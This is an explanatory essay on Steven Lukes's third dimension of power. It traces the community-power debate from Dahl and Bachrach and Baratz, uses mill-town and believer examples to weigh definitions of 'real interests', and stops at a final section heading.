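# Lukes's third dimension of power and the problem of identifying real interests

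## Three views of power

The third dimension of power, a concept in political and social theory, is power that secures compliance by shaping people's perceptions, beliefs and wants so that grievances do not arise. Steven Lukes, a British social theorist, proposed it in his short 1974 book *Power: A Radical View*. Earlier American studies of power had mostly looked for conflicts in which one side wanted something, another resisted and somebody won. Lukes argued that power can also prevent such conflicts, because people who lose by an arrangement may come to think it natural, or even good for them.

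Anyone who claims that power has shaped the wants of a contented group has to show what its members would want and prefer if they could choose independently of that power. Lukes calls these preferences the group's real interests. Critics reply that no observer can know them, and the dispute has lasted half a century.

Lukes came to the problem through an American debate about who runs cities. He retold that debate in the second edition of *Power* (Lukes 2005), which reprints the 1974 text almost unaltered between a new introduction and two new chapters.

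### Who runs the city

In the 1950s two sociologists published books that described American democracy as rule by a few. Floyd Hunter's *Community Power Structure* (1953) studied Atlanta, a city of half a million people that he disguised as "Regional City". Hunter found a small circle of leaders who agreed on most big questions, controlled what public and private agencies spent on health and welfare, and used the city's clubs and associations to keep unwelcome subjects out of public discussion. He reported warnings, threats to people's jobs and, in extreme cases, violence, but also that obedience had become a habit. C. Wright Mills made a similar case for the whole country in *The Power Elite* (1956). Mills wrote that the people at the top of the big corporations, the state and the military hold the posts that matter, and that holding them counts for more than whether they make any given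 decision.

Hunter identified powerful people by their reputation for power, and Mills by the positions they held. The sociologist G. William Domhoff notes that their opponents ridiculed both methods and treated the study of decisions as the gold standard. These opponents were called "pluralists" because they found power spread among many groups.

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, led the pluralists. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, Dahl (1958) complained that the belief that "they" run things can take a form that is almost impossible to disprove. If a skeptic says the mayor is in charge, the believer can answer that somebody behind the mayor is. Dahl proposed to test such claims by defining the supposed elite precisely, collecting a fair sample of key political decisions on which its preferences run against those of other groups, and seeing whether it regularly wins.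 The test fitted the definition of power he had given a year earlier, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

Dahl (1961), in *Who Governs?*, applied this approach to New Haven, Connecticut. He acknowledged that the city was unequal. In 1957 its fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of the assessed value of its real property. Dahl asked whether such advantages gave people control. He studied decisions in three areas of policy (urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations) and worked out for each one who had initiated the proposal that won, who had vetoed someone else's proposal, and whose proposal had failed. He scored these as successes and defeats and ranked people by their share of the successes.

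Only a few people had much direct influence in any one area, and they were mostly different people in each. Dahl called this a system of "dispersed inequalities". Before 1840 one small elite had held the wealth, social standing, education and public offices together, but by the 1950s a person with a lot of one often had little of another. Voters had little direct influence, but elected leaders acted with the next election in mind. Dahl noted that none of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed had hinted at a hidden clique of wealthy men.

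Domhoff re-examined the evidence in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* and disagreed. Dahl had compared 231 families from the city's debutante balls with 238 holders of property and business posts, and had found only 24 people on both lists. Domhoff redrew the lists, using membership of three social clubs to mark the upper class and shared directorships to mark the business community. On his count, 24 of the 25 directors of the First New Haven National Bank belonged to at least one of the clubs. This shows that the rich knew each other, but it does not meet Dahl's test, since people can belong to the same clubs and still lose a vote. Domhoff also found a bigger problem for Dahl in the notes of Dahl's own research team. An official of the redevelopment agency had told an interviewer that nothing got done in town without that bank's support. A bank with a veto is not a secret cabal, but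 it is hard to reconcile with the view that the business community was marginal.

Dahl's method depends on conflict because, to say that A changed what B did, a researcher needs to know what B would have done without A. Lukes calls this the relevant counterfactual. When the two sides openly want different things and A wins, it is clear what B would otherwise have done. When nobody disagrees, the researcher has to find the counterfactual some other way.

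Dahl himself knew that citizens' agreement can result from earlier influence. Leaders "also shape preferences", he wrote in *Who Governs?*, and he called the resulting ambiguities probably impossible to resolve from direct evidence. His partial answer was competition among leaders. United leaders can give citizens a single view, while divided leaders who appeal for support give them other sources of information. This is sensible, but it protects citizens only on matters that divide their leaders, and rivals for the mayor's office may still agree that some subjects are best left alone.

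### Issues that never come up

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made that possibility the centre of their attack in a 1962 article, "Two Faces of Power". They objected that Dahl had looked only at proposals that reached a decision. The political scientist Clarence Stone (2006) describes the article as a third way, neither elitist nor pluralist, since Bachrach and Baratz did not defend Hunter's use of reputations either. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called what Dahl had left out "nondecision-making", the practice of confining actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They took from an older political scientist, E. E. Schattschneider, the idea that every form of organisation favours the airing of some conflicts and the suppression of others.

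*Power and Poverty* (1970) lists the points at which a demand for change can be blocked. The powerful may suppress it before anyone voices it, keep it private, stop it before it reaches the people who could act on it, or wreck it when officials come to carry it out. None of these would appear in a tally of successes and defeats. Lukes adds that Dahl called the political system open to any dissatisfied group after studying only groups that had gained access to it.

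Even so, Bachrach and Baratz kept Dahl's assumption that power requires conflict. In an example from 1963, a sentry points his gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt, and the man halts. They argue that the sentry exercised power only if the man obeyed because of the gun. If he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the two have no conflict of values and the threat was irrelevant. The case is then one of authority, which they define as agreement based on reason. This is fair as far as it goes, but the soldier holds this value because of his training, and the example leaves out who trained him and for what purpose.

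Pluralist critics of Bachrach and Baratz objected that if someone keeps quiet because he expects to lose, nothing has happened, and nobody can study a non-event. Bachrach and Baratz partly conceded this in their 1970 book. They insisted that nondecisions are decisions, which a researcher can observe, and that the researcher must find people with grievances, either openly expressed or still kept outside politics. If there is no conflict, open or covert, they wrote, "the presumption must be that there is consensus". When everyone acquiesces, a researcher cannot tell a genuine consensus from an enforced one. They suggested that the problem might suit a philosopher better than a political analyst.

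Lukes noticed that Bachrach and Baratz's concession can mean two things, and they seem not to have decided which they meant. It could mean that power over people without grievances is impossible, or that such power exists but nobody can detect it, so a researcher cannot tell from people's contentment whether they are subject to it. Lukes rejected both claims. He held that such power exists and that evidence can bear on it.

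### One concept, three notions of interest

To compare these positions, Lukes separated the concept of power from what he called views of it, meaning ways of identifying power in practice. He argued that all talk of power rests on the thought that A affects B. But everyone affects everyone else all the time, so the concept also needs a test of which effects are significant. On his test, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that is contrary to B's interests. Talcott Parsons and Hannah Arendt instead tied power to a group's capacity to act together. Lukes thought that this hid what students of power wanted to explain, namely how some people get their way over others.

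The three views differ on what an interest is. Pluralists take people's interests to be the policy preferences they show by taking part in politics. Lukes calls this the liberal notion because it takes people as they are. Bachrach and Baratz also count grievances that have not entered politics, and Lukes calls their notion reformist. His own notion, which he calls radical, allows that people's wants may themselves come from a system that works against them. In that case, it takes their interests to be what they would want if they were able to make the choice.

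| | One-dimensional view (Dahl) | Two-dimensional view (Bachrach and Baratz) | Three-dimensional view (Lukes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour studied | Who prevails in decisions on key issues | Decisions, and nondecisions that keep issues out | Decisions, and control of the agenda by any means, including inaction and institutional routine |
| Kind of conflict | Open | Open or covert | Open, covert or latent (it would surface if people became aware of their interests) |
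| Notion of interests | Policy preferences shown in politics | Policy preferences and grievances | Policy preferences, grievances and real interests |

Each column includes the one to its left, so a researcher who holds the three-dimensional view can accept everything Dahl found about who won which vote. The review essay *Lukes on power* argues that "dimensions" is therefore the wrong word, because it implies separate quantities that vary independently, and suggests tools in a toolkit as a better image. The objection seems right, though the term is still used.

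A more serious complaint concerns the division into three views. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, points out that Dahl's 1957 definition does not mention interests, and that Bachrach and Baratz criticized only one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*. He argues that Dahl's concept was broad enough to cover all three "faces". Lukes accepts this last point but replies that the New Haven research was not guided by so broad a concept. In 2005 Lukes also withdrew part of his own 1974 definition. He now held that power is a capacity, which its holder may never need to use, and that people can use it to benefit others, as teachers and parents do. His earlier definition, he concluded, described domination, which is only one kind of power.

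Baldwin would go further and keep interests out of the definition of power altogether, as Dahl wanted to do. This has the practical merit of splitting the claim about hidden power into a causal question, whether A changed what B wants, and an evaluative one, whether the change was bad for B. An advertiser who persuades a man to prefer one harmless soap to another has changed what he wants without hurting anyone. Lukes's radical notion of interests joins the two questions, because what B would want if free of A's power is both the counterfactual and the standard of harm. Using one test for both questions is attractively simple, but a mistake about the counterfactual then undermines both answers.

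### A town that does not complain

In a hypothetical town, soot from a paper mill settles on the houses downwind, and the residents never complain to the council or to each other.

A researcher who follows Dahl checks the council minutes and finds no motion or vote on the smoke, and no losing side. Policy preferences do not clash over it, so there is no key issue to study. The researcher may find that the mill won or lost arguments about its taxes or a new road, but this method gives no grounds for saying that the mill has exercised power over anyone regarding the smoke.

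A researcher following Bachrach and Baratz's 1970 book would look beyond the council chamber and interview residents. If she met a nurse whose report on coughs never reached the agenda, or a millhand who dropped a petition after his foreman spoke to him, she would have evidence of covert grievances and a nondecision. She could then say that the mill had used power to keep the subject out of politics. But she finds nobody like that in this town. People shrug when she mentions the soot, in private as in public. Under the book's rule, she must presume that the consensus is genuine and end her inquiry.

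Lukes would have the researcher keep studying the town, because she now has to explain why the residents are indifferent to the mill's soot. Several explanations fit equally well. The soot may be harmless, and the residents may know that. They may think the wages make up for it. Baldwin complains that Lukes gives little attention to such costs, and a person can have an interest in both clean air and a job. The residents may not know what soot does to lungs, even though nobody has hidden it from them. Or the mill may own the newspaper, pay for the school and have taught the town for forty years that smoke means prosperity.

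Only the last of these would be a case of the third dimension, and even there the newspaper and the school are not enough to establish it. Lukes requires the researcher to give grounds for expecting that the residents would have thought or acted differently without the mill's influence, and to identify how the mill prevented this. The newspaper's back issues might well show how it did so. But she cannot learn from the minutes or the interviews whether the town would otherwise have minded the smoke, since the residents she can talk to grew up with the mill.

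## Power that works by shaping what people want

Under Bachrach and Baratz's rule, a researcher who finds no complaints in a town has to presume that its people agree with how things are. Lukes disputes the rule on pages 26 to 28 of the 2005 edition. He argues that the absence of grievance does not prove consent, because power need not meet resistance and preventing a grievance is at least as effective as defeating one.

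Lukes supports the first premise partly from his opponents' work. Bachrach and Baratz's list of the ways A can control B includes manipulation, where B complies without recognising who wants something from him or exactly what they want, and so has nothing to resist. Dahl's history of New Haven provides another case. A few patrician families ran the city in the early nineteenth century, and Dahl thought that the populace shared their belief in their right to do so. Lukes concludes that both sides wrongly took conflict to be necessary for power because their methods could detect power only where people were in conflict.

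Lukes puts the second premise as a question, asking whether it is not "the supreme exercise of power" to give people the desires you want them to have. He lists ordinary means of doing this, namely control of information, the mass media and upbringing. On page 28 he describes how people may come to accept their place because they cannot imagine an alternative, because they think the arrangement natural and unchangeable, or because they value it as God's will.

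A rhetorical question is weak support for a claim about effectiveness. Lukes gave a better reason in 2005, when he noted that power takes the least effort when its holder does not have to act. But shaping what people want can take more effort than winning a vote. In the same book, he quotes the American sociologist Barrington Moore on what it takes to pass a system of values from one generation to the next. Moore's list includes beatings, prison, bribes, firing squads and lessons in sociology.

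The conclusion doesn't depend on the strong premise. If power can sometimes stop a grievance from forming, then people may be silent because they really agree or because their agreement was manufactured. That is enough to defeat Bachrach and Baratz's rule that silence counts as consent, but it doesn't show that anyone has manufactured agreement in a particular quiet town. Lukes objects that treating silence as consent rules out manufactured agreement by definition. Treating silence as domination would likewise rule out real agreement by definition.

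### The counterfactual and the mechanism

Lukes keeps the causal core of Dahl's definition, but on page 43 he extends what A can get B to "do" to include thinking, wanting and feeling. Anyone who claims that A has exercised power in this wider sense must therefore show what B would otherwise have done, thought, wanted or felt, and the mechanism by which A made the difference.

A claim that power shaped what people want needs evidence of both a mechanism and a counterfactual, meaning what they would have wanted otherwise. Raymond Wolfinger, a pluralist, objected that when people don't behave as a theory of their interests predicts, either power has stopped them or the theory is wrong, and nobody can tell which. Evidence of a mechanism at least gives the researcher something to check besides the theory. But a mechanism alone is not enough either, since a mill can own a newspaper without influencing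 its readers.

Lukes takes his model from *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), in which the political scientist Matthew Crenson asked why some American cities took up the problem of dirty air so much later than others. East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally bad air, but East Chicago acted in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies.

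East Chicago's record is a reason to expect that Gary would have acted sooner without a dominant company. Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation for power kept people from raising the issue of pollution, because they anticipated how the company would react. When activists did approach its executives, they agreed that pollution was terrible and then did nothing. Crenson also compared interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that the pollution issue tended to fare badly where industry had a reputation for power.

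This is good evidence, but Gary also had a strong party organisation when East Chicago had none, so the company was not the only difference between them. The study also bears more on what the people of Gary managed to raise than on what they wanted, and Lukes places it on the borderline between his own view and Bachrach and Baratz's. Lukes assumes that people would rather not breathe poison, whether or not they say so, as long as clean air does not cost them their jobs. That is more than plausible, but it means that they already had the preference. It would be harder to prove that a company had changed what people wanted, and Lukes admits on page 49 that the counterfactual is sometimes "extraordinarily difficult" to justify.

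Even a well-supported counterfactual can mislead when more than one cause would have been sufficient. Suppose that the mill's newspaper and the town's church both teach that smoke means prosperity, and that either alone would have convinced the residents. Without the newspaper, they would still have believed it, so by the simple test the newspaper had no power over them. The same goes for the church. Lukes replies that both exercised "operative" power, and he reserves the word "effective" for cases where A made the difference. To test an operative claim, the researcher has to ask what would have happened without A or any other sufficient cause. The logic is sound but demanding, because she now has to work out what people would have thought in a town with neither the newspaper nor the church.

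The 2010 essay *Lukes on power* makes a different complaint, that the book has very little on the social mechanisms through which one group gains such influence over another. This is fair to the 1974 text, which relies mostly on Crenson's work. In 2005 Lukes urged researchers to look for observable mechanisms and for ways to disprove claims of such influence. He also turned to Pierre Bourdieu, a French sociologist who argued that people absorb their social position into habits of walking, speaking and holding themselves, so that it feels natural to them. Bourdieu's examples are rich, but Lukes asks whether Bourdieu's idea of social structure "inscribed" in bodies is more than a suggestive metaphor.

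### Doing nothing, not knowing, and acting as a group

The executives in Gary got their way largely by doing nothing. The phrase "exercising power" fits them badly because it suggests one person acting on purpose. Lukes drops these assumptions (p. 42) and uses the phrase to cover inaction, unintended effects and groups as well.

Inaction is the easiest of these to defend as an exercise of power. Most of the things people fail to do each day matter to nobody, but if a company's clear stand on smoke would have put smoke on the council's agenda, then its silence has a definite effect, which a researcher can investigate like any other. She still needs a baseline, which Lukes specified in 2005: the missing action must be one the agent could feasibly have taken and could reasonably be held responsible for not taking.

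Everything anybody does has consequences that nobody foresaw, so there must be a limit on which unintended effects count as exercises of power. On pages 53 and 54 Lukes compares two cases. A drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over the people who take it, he argues, even if its scientists and managers do not know about the danger, because the company could have found out. Cigarette makers did not exercise this power over smokers before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful, because the knowledge did not exist. So A can exercise power without knowing the effects of its actions, provided that A could have known them.

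Oddly, this limit means that the same advertisement can make the same people want to smoke, with the same damage to their lungs, and count as an exercise of power in one decade but not in an earlier one. Lukes accepts the limit because he thinks the point of locating power is to fix responsibility. The limit is irrelevant to whether advertising changed what people wanted, but calling that change an exercise of power requires a historical judgement about what the company could have learned at the time. Lukes concedes that such judgements raise problems of their own.

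Lukes also holds that a company, a class or an institution can exercise power if its members could have combined or organised to act differently. Otherwise he speaks of structural determination. He was arguing with Nicos Poulantzas, a Marxist theorist who defined power as an effect of the class structure. In 2005 Lukes returned to the question with the example of housing in big cities. Many people cannot find a decent home because lenders, developers, planners and buyers pursue their own ends, and nobody intends the result. But a landlord who turns certain tenants away does have power over them, and so do politicians who could remedy the shortage and fail to.

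### Neighbouring kinds of influence

Shaping what people want is easy to confuse with coercion and manipulation. The foreman of the paper mill coerces a man if he threatens to sack him for complaining about soot. The man still wants clean air, but he stops asking for it. If the mill's owner has the newspaper leave out a report on coughs, he manipulates the readers, who do not know anyone is steering them. Manipulation can be a means of third-dimensional power, but the third dimension is wider, because Lukes does not require the powerful to intend the effect.

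Ordinary upbringing is hard to separate from this kind of power, because all children get most of their wants from other people. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Lukes quotes with approval, points out that people come to like the foods they ate as children, and that the word "domination" would lose its use if it covered this. Yet the example meets both the requirement that the person would have wanted something else without the influence and the requirement that we know how the influence worked. A child who grew up elsewhere would have liked other dishes, and everyone knows how the taste came about. Meeting both requirements shows only that an influence made a difference. To call it domination, one must also show that it worked against the person's interests, which requires an account of what those interests are.

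Lukes has the most trouble with rational persuasion. Suppose that the mill's doctor shows the residents sound evidence that the soot is harmless, and they weigh it and agree. Lukes's answer to whether such persuasion is a form of power is "yes and no" (p. 36). The doctor has caused the residents to think something they would not otherwise have thought, so he has affected them significantly. But they accepted his reasons for themselves, and the change seems better attributed to the reasons than to the doctor. Lukes traces the difficulty to a conflict he associates with Kant, between causality on one side and autonomy and reason on the other, and he sees no way to resolve it.

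In 2005 Lukes reduced the problem when he described the third dimension as power that distorts people's judgement by misleading them. This description excludes the doctor's honest evidence and includes the owner's missing report. Cases in between are still difficult, such as a true report that the newspaper prints every week while it leaves out all the others.

### Can rulers produce resignation on purpose?

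The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster accepted that people trim their desires to fit what they can get, as the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. But in *Sour Grapes* (1983), he doubted that rulers can make people do this. He argued that some states of mind come only as by-products of something else, and that trying to bring them about gets in the way, as when a man stays awake because he is trying hard to sleep. Elster counted the beliefs and desires of resigned subjects among these states, so he found it implausible that rulers induce them deliberately. Nor does the benefit to rulers explain the resignation, unless someone shows how that benefit feeds back and keeps the resignation going.

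Lukes gives three replies on page 136. He first denies that such desires and beliefs are obviously by-products. He sees no reason why someone could not instil them deliberately, though he agrees that anyone who alleges this needs evidence. The comparison with sleep helps him here, because people cannot will themselves to sleep, but a mother can put her child to sleep by her own effort. Elster's argument is strongest against a ruler who announces what he is doing, but rulers can keep quiet about it. Lukes takes his example of deliberate shaping from John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Mill wrote that men wanted their wives to be willing slaves and had turned the whole force of education to that end. But Mill was arguing a case, and he had no women with a different upbringing to compare with the ones he knew.

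The second reply is that power can shape desires without anyone intending it. This is the strongest reply, because it holds even if Elster is right about by-products. But without a plan to uncover, the researcher has to find some other mechanism and show that the people who benefited could have known what they were doing. Finally, Lukes says that there may well be feedback of the kind Elster demands, but he identifies none in that passage, so this reply still needs support.

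### What Lukes changed later

When Lukes redefined power as a capacity in 2005, he warned against confusing it with the resources behind it. His example was the United States, whose military superiority in Vietnam did not amount to power. Under this definition, a counterfactual and a mechanism show that A exercised power on some occasion, and therefore has it, but failing to find such an occasion does not show that A lacks it. This makes claims about power harder to refute, a problem Dahl had complained about in 1958.

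Lukes later presented the third dimension as one way of securing domination, and he held that domination keeps people from living "as their own nature and judgment dictate". He also gave up the assumption that those who hold power and those subject to it each have a single, unified set of interests. For example, mill owners who teach their workers to love the smoke may serve the workers' interest in wages while harming their interest in healthy lungs.

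Lukes added on page 150 that the third dimension is never more than partly effective outside fictional dystopias. It works on particular areas of people's experience, and they can consent to power while resenting how its holders use it. He cites the philosopher Susan Bordo's observation that women who diet or have cosmetic surgery often know quite well what they are doing, because their happiness and income may depend on it. Partial effectiveness makes the idea more believable and should help researchers, since incomplete shaping ought to leave traces such as private doubts. But it also makes the limits of the concept less clear. A woman who sees through a standard of beauty and meets it because she benefits is responding to an incentive, and one can explain what she does without supposing that anybody has changed her wants.

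For the third edition, in 2021, Lukes wrote two more chapters, "Domination and Consent" and "Exploring the Third Dimension". They develop the theory further and add empirical cases, including surveillance capitalism (the business of collecting data on people's behaviour to predict and influence it) and the "toxic uncertainty" of people who live beside pollution and cannot tell what it is doing to them. The book came out again in March 2026 in the Bloomsbury Revelations series. According to the bookseller Hugendubel, this edition keeps the earlier introductions and all five chapters, and adds a new introduction on the power debate in the world today.

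## What "real interests" could mean

Lukes points out that saying something is in your interests implies that you have some claim to it (p. 37). Connolly (1972), in *On 'Interests' in Politics*, similarly starts from the premise that the concepts behind an explanation of politics determine which facts can become reasons for or against a moral claim. A researcher who chooses a definition of interests therefore partly decides who has cause to complain. Accusations of false consciousness also depend on the definition, because they charge a person with failing to recognise and act on his own interests, as McCoy puts it in a conference paper on the term.

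Writers in this dispute have used at least six definitions of real interests, and two cases that Lukes discusses help to tell them apart. One is a steelworker in a polluted town who would lose his job if his town controlled its smoke and other towns didn't. The other, which Lukes takes from the political theorist Clarissa Hayward, is a fundamentalist Christian who refuses life-saving treatment because she believes accepting it would violate God's will and damn her eternally. The steelworker has ordinary wants but poor options, while the believer rejects an option that most people would take.

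### Definitions that rely on what people choose

Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, called principles "want-regarding" if they take people's wants as given and consider only how far a policy satisfies them. Lukes builds the liberal notion of interests from this idea. On that notion, the steelworker's vote against smoke controls shows that defeating them is in his interest, and the believer's decision to send the doctor away shows that going without treatment is in hers. In 2005 Lukes broadened wants to include what people would choose if they had options they now lack (p. 81), so the steelworker's wish for both clean air and a job would also count. Barry himself held that it is against people's interests to lose the chance to satisfy wants they may have later. Unless the believer is right that the wants that matter most concern the next life, this makes her case harder, because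 she cannot satisfy later wants if she dies.

Lukes objected that this notion fails when someone has shaped people's wants. If a mill has taught a town to like smoke, the notion implies that more smoke is in the town's interest. People may also lack settled wants to consult. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Lukes cites, argues that preferences are not fixed things behind people's choices but are partly constructed by social situations and norms.

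Keith Dowding, a political scientist who uses rational choice theory, takes people's wants as given and looks at their options. He argues that a situation that restricts people's options works against their wider interests. Lukes takes this as one meaning of real interests, a person's "best interests", and applies it to the steelworkers of Gary (p. 148). Their best interest is to have both clean air and jobs, which would require pollution controls throughout the United States so that no town suffered for acting alone.

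This is the most convincing account of the steelworker, since it explains how he can choose sensibly and still do badly. But it needs a limit, because almost every fact of life restricts somebody's options. The steelworker would do better still with clean air, a job and a free house, so somebody has to say which of these a society could provide. The definition helps much less with the believer, who already has the option that would save her. An operation that her church permitted would be in her best interest, but if there is no such operation, Dowding's definition gives no reason to think she has chosen wrongly. Because Dowding takes wants as they are, his definition also cannot show that anyone has shaped them.

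Lukes quotes a "first approximation" to a definition of real interests by Connolly, an American political theorist (p. 154): policy x is more in a person's interest than policy y if, having experienced the results of both, that person would choose x as the result to have for himself. The words "for himself" exclude sacrifices made for others, so if the steelworker puts up with the smoke only to pay for his daughter's schooling, his choice does not show that the smoke is in his interest.

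The steelworker could come close to meeting the test if he spent ten years beside the mill and ten in a cleaner town on lower pay. His opinion would then count for more than the vote he cast before he had lived anywhere else. But the years away might also have changed his tastes, in which case his later choice would reflect a new want and perhaps show little about the interest he had before.

The test fails for the believer because she cannot experience both results and compare them. She could have the treatment and say what she thought of it, but refusing it would kill her. A researcher also could not let her experience damnation, the result she fears most. Other philosophers rely on information instead of experience and ask what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. But the believer may already know every medical fact and still refuse.

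In 1974 Lukes also connected real interests with choice, but he required the choice to be free from power. A steelworker may have lived in both towns and still give the answer his employer taught him. Lukes therefore held that B's real interests are for B to identify, by choosing under relative autonomy and, in particular, independently of A's power (p. 37).

It is hard to say how much of A's power the researcher should imagine away. If she removes only the steel company's influence on opinion, the steelworker still stands to lose his job, and he may still prefer the smoke. If she also removes the company's ability to lay him off, he no longer has to choose between his job and clean air, and he will surely take the clean air. Lukes's condition about Gary, that clean air should not lead to job losses, is reasonable for a town with a rich employer, but it removes the trade-off that makes the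 steelworker's position difficult.

The same problem arises with the believer and her church. If her pastor leaves the room, she may refuse treatment as firmly as before. If she had never belonged to the church, she would probably accept it, but most people would hold different convictions if they had grown up among different people. "Relative autonomy" could refer to either situation, and the two lead to conflicting conclusions about her real interests. In a note, Lukes conceded that his argument required a sustained discussion of autonomy and its conditions, and he referred readers to a book he had published the year before.

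### Definitions that do not ask people

Some Marxists tried to infer people's interests from their place in the economy. In 1923 the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács defined class consciousness as the reactions that would be "appropriate and rational" for a class's position in production, not the sum or average of what its members thought. This would suggest that the steelworker's real interest is in ending the kind of ownership that makes him damage his lungs for wages, whatever he says about it.

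The political scientist Adam Przeworski also explained politics by class but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He held that delusions cannot last on a mass scale, and that wage-earners consent to capitalism when they act as if they could improve their material conditions within it. So we cannot identify the steelworker's interest from his class without a theory of what capitalism can offer him. Class is even less useful for deciding whether the believer should accept treatment.

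Nelson Polsby, a pluralist colleague of Dahl's, complained that if analysts may assign a class its real interests, they can accuse it of false consciousness whenever it disagrees with them. Lukes wanted to avoid this objection. In a 1974 note he contrasted his view with that of the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf, who thought certain conflicting interests were inherent in social positions. Lukes said Dahrendorf had assumed what Lukes claimed was "empirically ascertainable".

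Claims about needs are easier to defend than claims about class interests because doctors and others can often check them. Raymond Geuss (quoted in the theologian Schubert Ogden's reading notes) defined needs by what an individual or a society requires to function successfully. On this view, people have an interest in meeting their needs whether or not they have made any judgement about them. In 2005 Lukes listed health, adequate nourishment, bodily integrity, shelter, personal security and an unpolluted environment among such "welfare interests". He wrote that conditions which damage your health are against your interests even if you actively seek them (p. 82). He drew in part on the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose "central capabilities" are the things people must be able to do and be to live a fully human life. Nussbaum thinks a list of them can win broad agreement across cultures.

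On this definition the smoke harms the steelworker however contented he is. But losing his income would harm him too, and the list of needs does not settle which loss he should accept. The list does give grounds for criticising the arrangement that makes him choose, as does Dowding's definition.

Gilabert, in *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, would add to the steelworker's list. He argues that real interests consist in engaging with goods that people have reason to want, even if they do not already want them. Under capitalism, he thinks, people have too little say over their work and too little chance to develop their talents. He thinks workers stay attached to these conditions partly because they mistakenly believe that work matters only as a source of income. By this standard, the steelworker could be badly off even with clean air and a steady wage. Many steelworkers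 might reply that they would rather have the wage and an early finish, and Gilabert would have to show that their reasons are worse than his.

The believer's refusal clearly goes against her welfare interest in staying alive. It is less clear whether it also limits her capabilities, because a hospital that offers treatment has given her the ability to live, and respecting her refusal does not take that ability away. Lukes also recognises an interest in well-being, which he ties to the long-term aims by which people judge their own desires and lives. Her faith supplies those aims, so her interest in well-being conflicts with her interest in health. Lukes asks which of the two is real (p. 147) but does not choose.

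### Overriding people for their own good

Suppose a court orders the believer's treatment and she survives. By the 1974 definition, the court exercised power over her only if it acted against her interests. If the treatment was in her real interests, the court seems to have exercised no power over her, even though it imposed the treatment against her will.

Lukes considered two answers to this puzzle (pp. 36–37). One is that A can have "short-term power" over B while their preferences conflict, but that this power ends if and when B recognises her real interests. He called such power "self-annihilating". The other is that almost any control over a person who objects violates her autonomy, in which she always has a real interest. On this view, the court cannot have served her real interests by forcing the treatment on her, even if it improved her health.

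Lukes was attracted by the appeal to autonomy but adopted the self-annihilating answer. He objected that the appeal to autonomy would turn most influence into power. On that view, for example, a father who pulls his protesting son out of the road would be acting against the boy's real interests. Lukes also saw that his own choice could seem to provide "a paternalist licence for tyranny". To guard against this, he insisted on evidence and made B the judge, choosing independently of A.

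The safeguard is a good one, but it works too late for the court, which has to act before the believer can say whether she agrees with its decision. If she never agrees, the judge can say that he was wrong or that she is still under her church's influence, and a judge who has already overridden her once may prefer to blame the church. If she does agree, it may be because she spent months among people who told her to be grateful. Lukes's condition rules out gratitude of that kind, but applying it requires working out what she would have thought without those people.

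David West, quoted on the blog Social Theory Applied, argued that Lukes's analysis keeps the perspective from which people justify paternalistic interventions. He proposed that A has power over B when A intrudes on the way B forms her own interests, so that nobody else has to say what those interests are. The judge's opinion about healthy living would then be irrelevant, but someone would still have to decide whether the believer's church had intruded on the way she formed her faith or had simply brought her up in it.

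In 2005 Lukes denied that the idea of real interests is inherently paternalist. He seems right, since one can think a church has misled a woman and still think courts should leave her alone. Gilabert also takes the worry about paternalism seriously, and the criticism he has in mind works by helping people reflect on and revise their own attitudes.

Under Lukes's 2005 definition of power, the court can have power over the believer and also benefit her, so the original puzzle no longer seems contradictory. But the court still seems to dominate her, since it leaves her less free to live by her own judgement.

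### No single list

In the 2005 edition, Lukes answered an objection he quotes from Ted Benton, that an outside observer always ends up assigning people their interests. He replied that this is less of a problem if what counts as real interests depends on the researcher's explanatory purpose, framework and methods, which the researcher must justify (p. 148). He saw no reason to believe in a "canonical set" of interests that would resolve moral conflicts or prove an explanation true. By "real interests", a researcher who explains class compromise as Przeworski does will mean material interests, while one who studies choice under constraints can mean best interests.

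"Real interests" can also mean central capabilities, as when Nussbaum judged the seclusion of women in parts of northern India incompatible with fully human functioning. The term can still mean what people would prefer under relative autonomy. Nussbaum reported that members of women's development groups in Andhra Pradesh quickly stopped thinking well of the traditions of deference they had once accepted. Lukes finds this evidence compelling, provided a researcher can show that the women were not under pressure from some other source.

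In 1974 Lukes claimed that identifying real interests "ultimately always rests on" hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. The evidence needed to test such a hypothesis depends on how real interests are defined.

| Definition of interests | What a researcher would have to find out | Does this show what people would want without A's power? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wants | What people choose, ask for and complain about | No |
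| Best interests | Which better options are possible, and whether people would take them | No, it takes their present wants as given |
| Choice after experience | What people choose once they have lived with both results | Only if A no longer influences the choice |
| Choice under relative autonomy | What people choose independently of A | Yes |
| Class position | What a theory of class implies about people in that position | No |
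| Needs or capabilities | What damages people's health or limits what they can do and be | No |

So the 1974 claim holds in a weaker form. Once a researcher has chosen one of these definitions, facts can often show that she has misjudged somebody's interests. In 1974 Lukes called interests an "irreducibly evaluative" notion and said that every view of power rests on some moral conception of them. He never said that facts alone would determine which definition to use.

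But Lukes gave up an important safeguard against paternalism. In 1974 he had one test for real interests, and the people concerned were the judges. Since 2005 he has allowed a researcher to adopt a framework, such as needs, in which those people's opinion doesn't decide the matter. She must still justify the framework, but to other researchers, who may share her assumptions.

The new account also lets a researcher judge harm without first settling what people would have thought under different conditions. In the mill town, a doctor could establish that soot damages the residents' lungs, whatever they would have thought of the soot if the mill had not owned the newspaper. This helps little in the believer's case, because she and her doctors disagree about what would harm her. They can prove that she will die without the treatment, but she may already accept that.

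## The objection that real interests cannot be identified

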